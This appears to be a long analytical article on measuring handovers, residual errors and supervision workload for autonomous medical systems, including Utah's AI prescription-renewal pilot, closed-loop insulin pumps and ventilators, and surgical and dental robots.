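The car industry argued about this first. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their *disengagements*, the times when the technology failed and handed back control or the safety driver took over for safety. Reporters and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with one disengagement per 18,050 miles against one per 13,219. Baidu's figure was based on six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million miles.

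Companies including Waymo and Cruise disputed the measure. A car on a quiet suburban road has fewer reasons to disengage than one in central San Francisco, and companies had some discretion over which events to report. The ranking also created a bad incentive, because a safety driver who waits another second to see whether the car recovers improves the company's figure but makes the test more dangerous.

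Disengagements are still useful for finding faults. Waymo, for example, has rerun them in simulation to estimate whether a collision would have followed if the driver had not taken over. Clinical evaluations also have to estimate what would have happened without the interruption. This is somewhat easier for driving, because the movements of nearby cars over the next few seconds are easier to model than a patient's health over the next 90 days.

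### Utah's figures as shares of all cases

The Doctronic pilot's five-month results, which Utah published in May 2026, also cover the handovers. As TechTarget reports, physicians agreed with 69% of them and found the other 31% overly cautious. The pilot's percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them to shares of all cases:

| What the software did | What the physician thought | Calculation | Share of all cases |
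|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal appropriate | 72% × 91% | 65.5% |
| Recommended renewal | More information needed | 72% × 9% | 6.5% |
| Handed over | Handover appropriate | 28% × 69% | 19.3% |
| Handed over | Handover overly cautious | 28% × 31% | 8.7% |

The software and the physician agreed in about 85% of cases, below the 91% in the headlines. The software handed over 8.7% of cases that a physician thought it could have renewed, and recommended renewal in 6.5% of cases that a physician wanted to hold.

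The overly cautious handovers are the clearest needless stops in the table. They take up a physician's time, and they may leave a patient waiting for a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that any safety analysis should count this sort of harm too, and cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed. (That estimate covers every reason for missing doses, so faster renewals could prevent only part of it.)

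In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of these cases. The state saw less urgency and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That position makes sense because a change that removes needless handovers will usually remove some useful ones. Suppose that, in 1,000 requests, the company eliminates all 87 overly cautious handovers but also loses 10 of the 193 appropriate ones. The handover rate would fall from 28% to about 18%, and as many as 10 more unsuitable renewals would go through unless a physician stopped them.

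The largest group, the uninterrupted 65.5% that the software recommended and the physician approved, matters most for residual error, but the published percentages don't include an error rate for it. If 1% of these actions were wrong, about 7 in every 1,000 requests would end in a prescription the patient should not have had, and no number in the table would change.

### Wanting more information

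A physician who asks for a kidney test does not yet know whether the drug is safe to continue, so the 6.5% is not the software's error rate. To count the errors, the state would need to report how many patients in these interrupted cases eventually received the same prescription, how many received a different dose, and how many stopped the drug.

A second physician reviewed these cases and, Fierce Healthcare reports, disagreed with the request for more information in most of them. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the software's recommendations. Neither did in about 3% of recommendations, or 2% of all cases.

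The 97% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had held, so the review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and wanted more information in, say, 5% of them, that would have added about 33 doubtful cases per 1,000 requests. In a fair comparison, the second physician would review a random sample of both held and approved requests.

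The second review reversed about two-thirds of the first physicians' holds, which shows how much physicians differ from one another. Agreement with a single physician is therefore an imprecise measure, and a difference of a few percentage points between two versions of the software might only reflect which physicians were on duty.

### What the reviewers could see

The physicians judged each renewal from what the software had gathered. Their agreement shows that the recommendation followed sensibly from the software's summary, even though the summary may have been wrong or incomplete.

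They also knew what the software had recommended. In a June letter to the Medical Licensing Board, the American College of Physicians (2026) raised the problem of automation bias, in which clinicians trust an automated recommendation too much. It said that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and asked for evidence on whether the software misses clinically important problems. The college also treated the held renewals as a reason to keep physicians involved. The second review weakens that argument because it overturned most of the holds, but the concern about missed problems remains.

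Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They may well have been careful, but they were judging their employer's product. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state has since started an independent review.

A better test would give an independent physician the patient's full health record and hide the software's recommendation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the record might show, for example, an unusual reaction after a single dose, a clinician's suspicion that the patient was passing the drug on to others, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient taking an antidepressant, which affects whether the drug is still suitable.

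In May the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that it record why any decline. This would make fuller audits possible for some patients, but they would not be a random sample. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate the office cites, and those patients may have few recent records to share. The office said it could not yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, partly because nobody knows how patients who choose the service differ from those who don't.

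### The plan to reduce review

Sources differ on how long physicians would check every renewal in advance. Becker's Hospital Review reported that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the software would handle that class alone. The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed with Doctronic sets the threshold at the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), originally published by *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure.

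The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, so the version in the press, with 250 per class, would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. With 250 patients in total, a small class such as anti-clotting drugs might contribute only a handful of cases. Even 250 cases per class would be too few to rule out rare harms.

In the second phase, the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the prescriptions have gone out. This would be a full audit of uninterrupted actions, and it could be the pilot's best evidence about the software if the reviewers can see more information than the software collected. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in this phase. In the third phase, the agreement requires a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals.

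The performance benchmarks in the agreement are less helpful. In the first phase they are the share of requests that the software approves, its agreement with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical problem. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, then patient satisfaction and speed. None of these benchmarks measures residual error, and the agreement sets no passing score for any of them. Doctronic must report harms it learns of, but a patient whose old prescription slowly damages their kidneys may never realize that the drug is the cause, and so may never tell the company.

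In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to be suspended. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. One of its clinical objections was that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Auditing only whether each renewal was safe would miss this harm, because the old drug may be safe even when a better one is available.

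The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every refill. They said the software would have to show consistent safety before the next phase, and that reviewers analysed each disagreement between software and physician and scored it for risk. They also invited the board to examine agreement and escalation rates.

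This is a reasonable answer to the fear that patients were already receiving unchecked prescriptions. Its weakness as evidence for moving to the second phase is that it checks only interrupted cases. If the software and the physician both miss a dangerous interaction, they agree, so the case receives no risk score. Doctronic's agreement begins to address this by requiring its monthly reports to include excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. Those excerpts would be more useful if an outside physician checked them against the patients' health records.

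The agreement also provides for a language model to review every patient interaction for quality and safety. This review is cheap enough to cover all the uninterrupted cases, and it might find errors that a tired physician would miss. But it cannot replace the audit, because a laboratory result missing from the transcript is unavailable to both the first model and the reviewing model.

In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that physicians were still reviewing all refills and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

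Utah has been more specific about when it will reduce review in one of its newer pilots. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla Health's acne software must reach at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and miss no "hard stops", cases it must pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug. The hard-stop condition comes closer to measuring residual error, but it needs the number of unqualified patients as a denominator, because the software would meet it automatically if there were none. The agreement condition also needs a firm definition. Doctronic's software would fail a 95% test on its first review, with 91%, and pass on its second, with 97%, although the recommendations were the same.

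In October, Utah also announced a network of outside evaluators who will assess the products' expected benefits and possible failures, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state makes the final decision on which companies may take part. For the renewal pilots, the evaluators could start by reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen approved prescriptions alongside the patients' full health records.

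## Interruptions in closed-loop devices and surgical robots

Insulin pumps and hospital ventilators already treat patients automatically for days at a time. They measure the patient continuously, so researchers can check how patients did during the hours when nobody intervened. They can't do this with Utah's figures for prescription renewals. Surgical robots have produced less evidence so far, but stopping an operation halfway can hurt the patient, a problem that renewal software mostly avoids.

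### How a closed loop works

A closed-loop device measures the effect of its own treatment and adjusts the treatment to match. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which is the part that delivers the treatment. In an insulin pump, the process runs roughly like this:

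1. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose every few minutes.
2. The control algorithm, or controller, compares the estimate with a target and calculates a dose.
3. The pump delivers the insulin, glucose changes, and the next reading feeds into the next calculation.
4. If the sensor fails, or the pump has run at its maximum rate for too long without bringing glucose down, the device ends automatic mode.
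5. The pump falls back to a fixed rate that somebody chose in advance, and alerts the user.
6. The user checks their glucose, corrects it if necessary, fixes the fault and restarts automatic mode.

Steps 4 to 6 are a handover. The fallback setting allows treatment to continue when automation stops. A log should record interruptions to automation separately from interruptions to treatment, because an hour on a fixed insulin dose carries a different risk from an hour with no insulin.

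The FDA recommends that devices log every mode switch and the number of clinician interventions, which makes many interruptions easy to count. However, some mode switches are planned and are not interruptions. For example, an automated anaesthesia system may switch between separate controllers for putting a patient under, keeping them there and waking them up. If an electrical surgical tool disrupts the brain-wave sensor and the anaesthetist has to take over, that is an interruption caused by a technical failure.

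A controller that works well can also hide a patient's deterioration. Suppose a system adjusts a drug to keep blood pressure normal while the patient is bleeding internally. The dose climbs but the pressure stays normal, so the alarm that falling pressure would otherwise set off doesn't sound, and nobody has a reason to intervene until the drug reaches its limit. The log would show hours of uninterrupted automation followed by an emergency. Evaluators should therefore look at the dose as well as the pressure.

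Most of these devices use conventional control engineering. According to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, Medtronic's pumps use PID control, which bases the dose on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Omnipod 5 and several competitors use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast. Diabeloop's DBLG1 combines a model of the body with machine learning. The ventilators discussed below use formulas for the work of breathing, and the dental robots follow a plan made before the operation. Only the experimental surgical robot SRT-H learned its movements from examples. For all of these devices, a lack of interruptions does not necessarily mean that the device performed well.

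### Time in automated mode

Studies of insulin pumps usually report *time in automated mode*, the percentage of time that the pump spends adjusting insulin by itself. This measure is convenient because the device records it automatically, but it is a poor guide to how often automation stopped. For example, two hypothetical users might each spend 95% of a week in automated mode and the other 8.4 hours in manual mode. If one switches to manual for a single long night and the other drops out of automated mode 12 times for 42 minutes each, the second probably has a much worse week.

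"Automated" also covers more than one state. In *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (2025), the median user spent 99% of the time in automated mode, with about 96% in full automation and 2%, or about half an hour a day, in "limited" automation. Limited automation is effectively a fallback mode. The pump enters it when, for instance, it loses the sensor signal, and then delivers background insulin without responding to glucose.

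Sometimes the data can't show which state a device was in. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which followed users of an open-source system, gives the median time under automatic adjustment as "at least 83%", because the device data could not classify the other 17%. It was also unclear how many people stopped using the system. Of 558 participants, 77 stopped sending data within six months, but only 15 of them were known to have stopped using it, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Reporting this range is better than treating missing data as either perfect automation or failure.

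### Why people gave up the early insulin systems

The FDA approved the first commercial system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. It was a hybrid closed loop, in which Auto Mode controlled background insulin but users still had to enter their carbohydrates and blood glucose for mealtime doses (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019, *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*).

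Many users found the closed-loop system's Auto Mode too much work. *Closed-loop systems* (2024), a review of users' experiences, cites real-world studies in which 33% of adults had given it up after 12 months and 30% of children had done so after six months. The main reasons were sensor-error alerts, frequent calibrations and finger-prick tests, and too many alarms. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that only about half of young users were still in Auto Mode after six months. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, average time in Auto Mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

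These users were both supervisors and patients, and many decided that supervising the device was worse than doing its job by hand. Counting interruptions per hour of automation would miss this decision, because people who stop using the device contribute no more hours. Suppose five users spend 90% of their time in automated mode and another five spend 40%, for an average of 65%. If the second five stop using the device, the average among the remaining users rises to 90%. A study should keep everyone who started in the denominator and count the hours after someone quits as zero automation, or at least report how many people quit and why.

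### Current insulin systems

Medtronic's successor to the 670G removed many of its annoyances. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes the FLAIR study, which compared the two directly and found that the newer system gave fewer system alerts and kept glucose in the target range for longer. The Hospitalist reports that participants in another study of the newer system spent 95% of their time in automatic mode, compared with 33% for those who had previously used the 670G.

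Recent figures for Omnipod 5 are similar. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), the median was 98% in the first month after starting and 97% in the third, with little sign of the decline seen in early systems. *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults* (2026) followed 75 people for a further 12 months after a randomised trial. Only one withdrew early, because they moved out of France. This is a large improvement, but 74 of the 75 had already been using a non-automated Omnipod pump before the trial, and people who dislike wearing that pump would have been unlikely to take part.

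Patients can miss their glucose goals even when an insulin pump runs automatically almost all the time. In the 2025 Omnipod study, the median user's time in range rose by 16 percentage points, and the share of users who met the standard goal of more than 70% of time in range rose from 13% to 35%. But about two-thirds still missed that goal while their pumps ran automatically 99% of the time. Judging the system by its lack of interruptions would therefore have overestimated how well these patients were doing.

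Insulin researchers can see this gap because they report time in range alongside time in automated mode. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), a review of randomised trials, found that automation added about 9 to 12 percentage points to children's time in range without increasing dangerously low glucose. The gains were most consistent where children kept using their devices. The review describes this pattern as tentative because it comes from comparing different trials, and lists better measurement of the burden on families as a research priority.

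### When the patient is the supervisor

Patients who supervise their own insulin pumps do so around the clock, and alarms interrupt sleep, school and meetings. Low glucose can also cause confusion, so the patient may be least able to respond when the need is greatest. A parent usually supervises a young child's pump, and may be in another room when an alarm goes off.

The user of a hybrid closed-loop system supervises it in two ways. The pump adjusts background insulin without the user's approval, but the user can intervene while it runs. For mealtime doses (boluses), a calculator suggests an amount, which the user reviews and can change before release. A study that adds the two together would mix minute-by-minute adjustments with a few deliberate decisions a day.

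The trial in newly diagnosed children gives separate figures for mealtime decisions. Users started a median of 4.7 boluses a day, and the median rate of overriding the calculator was between 2% and 4%, depending on age group. For a typical child, that is roughly one override a week. Among teenagers, at least a quarter never overrode the calculator, and at least a quarter overrode it 19% of the time or more. The teenagers may have differed in their needs or in how much they trusted the software. To tell which, an evaluator would have to check the overrides and a sample of accepted doses against the glucose readings that followed.

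### Automated ventilation in intensive care

In intensive care, the supervisor is a professional with several patients. INTELLiVENT-ASV is a ventilator mode that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath. Staff enter the patient's height and sex, target ranges and pressure limits. The ventilator then adjusts, breath by breath, the size and rate of breaths, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*).

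The largest test so far is the ACTiVE trial, which Sinnige and colleagues (2026) reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomly assigned patients to INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a strict protocol. The analysis covered 1,201 of the 1,514 randomised patients. Investigators enrolled patients in an emergency, sought written consent afterwards, and excluded those for whom they never obtained it.

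Automation did not get patients off the ventilator sooner. The main outcome, days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28, had a median of 16.7 with automation and 16.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal by intensive care doctors, 37.2% of the automated group and 36.5% of the conventional group died within 28 days. Fewer patients in the automated group had severely low oxygen (16.0% against 21.1%) or needed rescue treatments such as being turned face down (14.4% against 20.3%), but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. Ventilation quality was better with automation in the 13% of patients who had enough data to measure it.

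The trial shows that a closed loop can run for most of a critically ill patient's time on a ventilator, with outcomes close to those of expert staff following a protocol. Automation might compare more favourably in hospitals with fewer or less experienced staff. The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation is a little strong, because the trial aimed to show a benefit and the confidence interval for deaths runs from a 14% lower risk to a 25% higher one.

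Patients in the automated group spent a median of 96% of their hours in the assigned mode. During the other 4%, the ventilator might have been performing poorly, or staff might have preferred manual control for an unrelated reason. These reasons matter more than the percentage, but a yes-or-no record of the mode doesn't include them.

INTELLiVENT-ASV can also restore support without a clinician's help. When it tests whether a patient is ready to breathe with less support, it returns to the earlier level if the patient's breathing weakens or oxygen falls, and it logs the change. No clinician takes over, so these events are not handovers. They are worth counting separately, because a patient who needs support restored ten times in a day is in a different condition from one who never does.

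### Fewer changes, more alarms

Several studies have counted how often staff change the ventilator's settings, a measure many researchers use as a proxy for workload. *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation in postoperative cardiac surgery* (2025) used data from POSITiVE, a randomised trial in 220 patients, and covered up to the first three hours of ventilation. Botta and colleagues studied 53 intensive care patients, who each spent three hours in an automated mode and three in a conventional mode, in random order. An older randomised study, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, followed 24 patients with severe lung injury for 48 hours.

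| Patients | Measure | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| After heart surgery | Manual changes to ventilation, per hour | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| After heart surgery | Manual actions to manage alarms, per hour | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| After heart surgery | Critical alarms, per hour | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| General intensive care | Manual changes to oxygen settings, mean per patient in about 3 hours | 1.3 | 2.1 |
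| General intensive care | Oxygen-related alarms, mean per patient in about 3 hours | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| General intensive care | Total duration of those alarms, mean minutes per patient | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Severe lung injury | Manual changes, median in 48 hours | 2 | 17 |

All three studies found fewer manual changes with automation, but the two right-hand columns count different things. Staff deliver conventional ventilation by changing settings, whereas a manual change in automated ventilation means that someone adjusted or overrode what the machine was doing. The drop from 17 changes to 2 therefore shows how much work the machine took over, but not that it made few errors. Only the 2 changes under automation can include interruptions, and some of those changes may have been routine adjustments to a target.

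The alarm results are less encouraging. The heart surgery patients had about the same number of critical alarms in both groups, and staff took fewer actions to manage them under automation. In general intensive care, there were about five times as many oxygen-related alarms with automation. Botta and colleagues point out that some of these alarms, such as the one that sounds when the oxygen controller switches itself off, do not exist in conventional modes. The nurses and doctors were experienced with the system, so poor training probably doesn't explain the increase. Blood oxygen levels were no better or worse with automation.

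An alert takes attention even when automation continues, so five more alarms could outweigh the benefit of one fewer setting change in three hours. Whether they do depends on how long each alarm and setting change takes to handle, which the counts don't measure. In the heart surgery study, nurses rated their acceptance of automated ventilation 8 out of 10, compared with 7 for conventional ventilation. This suggests they found automation helpful overall, at least for stable patients in their first few hours.

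Goossen, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, reviewed studies of six commercial closed-loop modes and concluded that researchers had seldom reported safety and had not studied staff workload enough. Botta and colleagues say that no study had specifically examined the workload of intensive care staff in relation to ventilation. A main hypothesis of the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* is that automation will reduce staff workload.

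### Dental implant robots in patients

*The evolution of robotics* describes two Chinese dental implant robots that already operate on people. With Remebot, the surgeon pulls the robotic arm into the patient's mouth. The robot then drills the bone or places the implant as planned while the surgeon watches, and the surgeon pulls the arm out. Yakebot moves to the site on its own, and the surgeon sends it commands with foot pedals. It automatically stops drilling at the planned depth and returns to its starting position.

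These robots stop routinely, so a log of every halt would make them look unreliable. An evaluation needs to separate the planned stop at full depth from a surgeon's unplanned pause and from a stop that the robot makes after detecting a fault. If a surgeon finishes by hand, the automated procedure has been abandoned, and this should be counted separately from cases where the surgeon corrects the drill's position and lets the robot continue. The abandonment rate should include every patient for whom staff set up the robot, because it would be zero by definition if researchers counted only completed robotic implants.

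Some of the published evidence comes from reports on single patients. *The Application of Autonomous Dental Implant Robots in Avoiding Maxillary Sinus* (2026) describes a robot that placed tilted implants around the sinus, the air space above the upper back teeth, and reports that their final positions closely matched the plan. *Case report and literature review* (2024) describes a robot placing an implant in a site with severe bone loss, and calls for more trials to verify the system's reliability. These reports show that difficult robotic operations are possible, but they can't show how often procedures are paused or abandoned, because each covers one patient and dentists are more likely to write up an unusual success than a case in which they stopped using the robot.

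### SRT-H on pig gallbladders

SRT-H is a more ambitious robot that has not yet operated on a living patient. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025, *SRT-H*) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot has two learned parts. One generates instructions in ordinary language from video, including corrections when the other makes a mistake. The other turns each instruction into movements of the surgical tools. The robot completed its part of the operation, clipping and cutting the tubes connected to the gallbladder, on all eight specimens without human intervention.

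The count of zero interventions covers only help from people. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that if the clipper misses the artery on the first attempt, the robot detects the miss and tries again. This is useful, but in a patient, a missed clip could injure tissue before the robot corrects it. A future trial should log each self-correction and what the tool touched, because one robot might need two attempts per operation and another 20, even if neither needed human help.

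Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* also reports that the robot responded to voice commands from the team while operating on a realistic model. In a clinical study, a spoken "move the left arm a little" would be a correction made without stopping the robot. Researchers should say whether anyone gave such commands during the runs they describe as autonomous.

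Tissue experiments have other limits as measures of interruption. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true intervention rate as high as 31%, even if the gallbladders were independent and typical. A specimen doesn't bleed, breathe or develop a bile leak three days later. The person watching has little reason to stop the robot early, because another attempt can't harm a patient. A surgeon operating on a patient would probably step in sooner, so the same robot could have a higher interruption rate in its first clinical trial even if it performed no worse.

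### When stopping does harm

Stopping a treatment that is under way can be much more dangerous than blocking a prescription renewal, which mainly delays the patient's medication. Insulin pumps use short-acting insulin, so if delivery stops altogether, a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours. A patient who depends on a ventilator is in danger within minutes if ventilation stops. This is why, in the FDA's example of a fallback mode, the device alerts the user and keeps delivering treatment at a preset level after a sensor comes loose.

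The safest way for a surgical robot to respond to an interruption depends on what it is doing at the time. A surgeon closes the artery to the gallbladder with clips before cutting it. If the robot stops before the cut, a surgeon can take over without much urgency, but if it stops when the artery is cut and a clip is loose, the surgeon must control the bleeding while working out where the robot's tools are. Holding still may also be wrong, because a drill that freezes inside a patient's jaw can do damage if the patient moves. A drill that withdraws along its own path is less likely to cause harm.

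A checkpoint before an irreversible step allows the decision to stop to be made while stopping carries little risk. In the gallbladder operation, the natural checkpoint is after the clips are on and before the first cut. Studies should report stops before and after the irreversible step separately, because a robot that hands over four times at checkpoints may be safer than one that hands over once in the middle of a cut.

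The danger of stopping also makes a low interruption rate harder to interpret. A surgeon who sees the robot drifting may let it continue because taking over halfway seems riskier. The log then shows an uninterrupted operation, even though the surgeon had doubts. Asking surgeons after each procedure whether they considered stopping would identify some of these cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that robots should be able to slow down as well as stop or hand back control, which would give the surgeon a less drastic option. The log should include these slowdowns too.

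Users need time and information to take over from a device. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react and whether they can reach the controls. It also says the device should show how much drug it has delivered, the patient's recent vital signs and why it changed mode. A useful measure is the time from the alert until the patient is stable under human control, which may be much longer than the time until somebody silences the alarm.

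Restarting automatic mode after an interruption can also cause harm. If a pump loses its sensor and the user injects insulin by hand, the pump may not account for that dose when automatic mode resumes. It could then deliver too much insulin and lower the patient's glucose too far. The FDA recommends that, before resuming, devices prompt the user to report any treatment given during the interruption. An evaluation should follow patients for a while after each restart, because harm may occur after the log marks the interruption as over.

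### What transfers to software

Software that prescribes, orders tests or talks to patients can borrow several of these measures, with some changes:

| Measure from devices | Software that orders or prescribes | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Time in automated mode | Share of requests completed without a person | Share of conversation time without a person, plus the number of exits |
| Time in limited automation | Requests handled without a normal data source, such as the pharmacy record | Time spent only collecting symptoms, after the system has stopped giving advice |
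| Manual changes | Orders edited or blocked, per 100 | Corrections per 100 conversations |
| Alarms | Alerts per clinician per shift | Alerts per supervisor per hour |
| Users who give up automation | Clinicians who go back to doing the task by hand | Patients who leave, and supervisors who ask to stop |
| Time in target range | No direct equivalent; needs tests or follow-up | No direct equivalent; needs follow-up |

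The last row shows the biggest difference. A ventilator that gives too little oxygen will usually measure the result within minutes and correct it. Renewal software that recommends the wrong drug gets no signal of the error unless the patient reports a problem or somebody orders a test.

The hard limits used in closed-loop devices carry over only partly to clinical AI software. A ventilator can be set never to deliver less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air, and prescribing software can have a maximum dose or a list of permitted drugs. False reassurance has no equivalent limit, so a chatbot can stay within every limit on its topics and still persuade a patient with chest pain to delay seeking care.

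Fallback settings are also hard to apply to prescription renewals. The nearest equivalent to a preset insulin rate would be a few days' supply of the patient's existing drug while a physician reviews the request. This would help most patients who need their blood-pressure tablets, but it would be wrong if the software stopped because the drug might be causing harm. The fallback for a renewal therefore has to depend on why the software handed over the request.

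The idea of a checkpoint carries over from implant robots to conversations, although positioning accuracy, the usual measure for those robots, does not. The time to check a diagnosis or a change of medicine is before the software sends it. As with robots, stopping can do harm. If a supervisor ends the session just after a chatbot has asked a patient about suicidal thoughts, the patient may be left with a blank screen, so the person taking over should be ready to speak before the software stops.

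## Measuring the work of supervision

Keeping a clinician ready to take over from a chatbot uses clinical time, even on a day when the chatbot runs without interruption. If supervising takes longer than the task used to, the software has added work, even if interruptions are rare. A trial therefore needs to measure *net workload*, the work of supervision minus the clinical work the system replaces.

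Supervision has five parts: watching the system, reviewing its proposals, taking over cases, finding out what has happened so far in a case, and recording what was done. In a hypothetical clinic, renewal software processes 60 requests an hour. It hands over 15 to supervisors and recommends renewal for the other 45, and the supervisors review these recommendations before release.

| Part of the work | Calculation | Minutes |
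|---|---|---|
| Watching | None, because there is nothing to watch | 0 |
| Reviewing recommendations | 45 × 1 minute | 45 |
| Taking over | 15 × 2 minutes | 30 |
| Recovering context | 15 × 1 minute | 15 |
| Recording | 15 × 1 minute | 15 |
| Total supervision | | 105 |
| Clinical work replaced | 60 × 2 minutes | −120 |
| Net workload | | −15 |

If physicians used to take two minutes to approve a renewal, the software saves 15 minutes per 60 requests, an eighth of the old workload. But if they took 90 seconds, the old total was 90 minutes, and the software adds 15. A fast baseline is realistic, since Utah's AI office describes clinicians approving refills from a queue with little review. Such quick approval may also be a poor standard of care, so a study should compare the quality of the two processes as well as their speed.

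Recovering context is the easiest part of supervision to overlook. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that sorts readings from patients monitored at home by urgency. Clinicians took a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the clinician, while the agent took 94.5 seconds. But the clinicians were given a summary of each patient's history, medications and recent visits, while the agent had to find this information itself. A physician who takes over a case without a summary also has to find it. In the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues report that some doctors found the chatbot's transcripts inefficient because the transcripts arrived outside the usual preparation time, so the doctors reviewed the same patient more than once.

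### Five ways to measure it

| Method | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software logs | Time on screen, for every case | Can't distinguish reading from absence, and misses phone calls |
| Time-and-motion observation, in which an observer times each activity | Work away from the screen, and switching between tasks | Expensive, and people may work differently when watched |
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | Depends on memory and on who replies |
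| Secondary task | Attention left over from supervising | Uses up attention itself |
| After-hours record use | Work that spills into evenings and weekends | Doesn't show what caused it |

Researchers who use logs have to decide when inactivity means that the clinician has left. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, in 14 emergency departments. Its measure of editing time excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. A physician reading a long draft closely might not use either for more than a minute, so the measure could have missed some of the most careful checking.

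The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Kashiouris and colleagues used a three-question version and found that the average score fell by 40 points out of 100 after the scribe was introduced. The evidence for such a large improvement is weak, because only 25 of 329 clinicians answered beforehand and 15 afterwards, and most of the 15 had probably not answered the first time. Clinicians who liked the scribe may also have been more willing to reply.

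A low workload score is ambiguous in the same way as a low interruption rate, because a supervisor who has stopped checking also has little work to do. Researchers should report workload alongside the share of errors that supervisors caught.

In the secondary-task method, supervisors do a second job whenever they can spare the attention, and researchers measure how much of it they complete. In *Plan or not* (2014), people solved puzzles while working with a robot on a search-and-rescue task, and they had more time for the puzzles when the robot could plan for itself. This method is better suited to simulations than to work with real patients, because the second job might cause a supervisor to miss an error.

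Measuring use of the record after hours can reveal work that has moved outside the working day. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 99 clinicians with access to DAX, Microsoft's AI scribe. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but time in the record after hours increased. Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per visit, nearly all the time these clinicians had been spending on documentation. Possible explanations for the after-hours increase include clinicians postponing their checking or choosing to leave work earlier and finish at home. Interviews could help distinguish between these.

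### Field studies of checking AI's work

Much of the field evidence on review time comes from software that drafts text for clinicians. These products don't act by themselves, but checking a draft message is similar to reviewing an action before release.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks. For each patient message, the clinician saw an AI draft and could start from it or from a blank page. The researchers split the 919 replies by how closely the final text matched the draft:

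| Median time in seconds | Blank page | Draft, at least 10% match | Draft, less than 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting to reply | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Writing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

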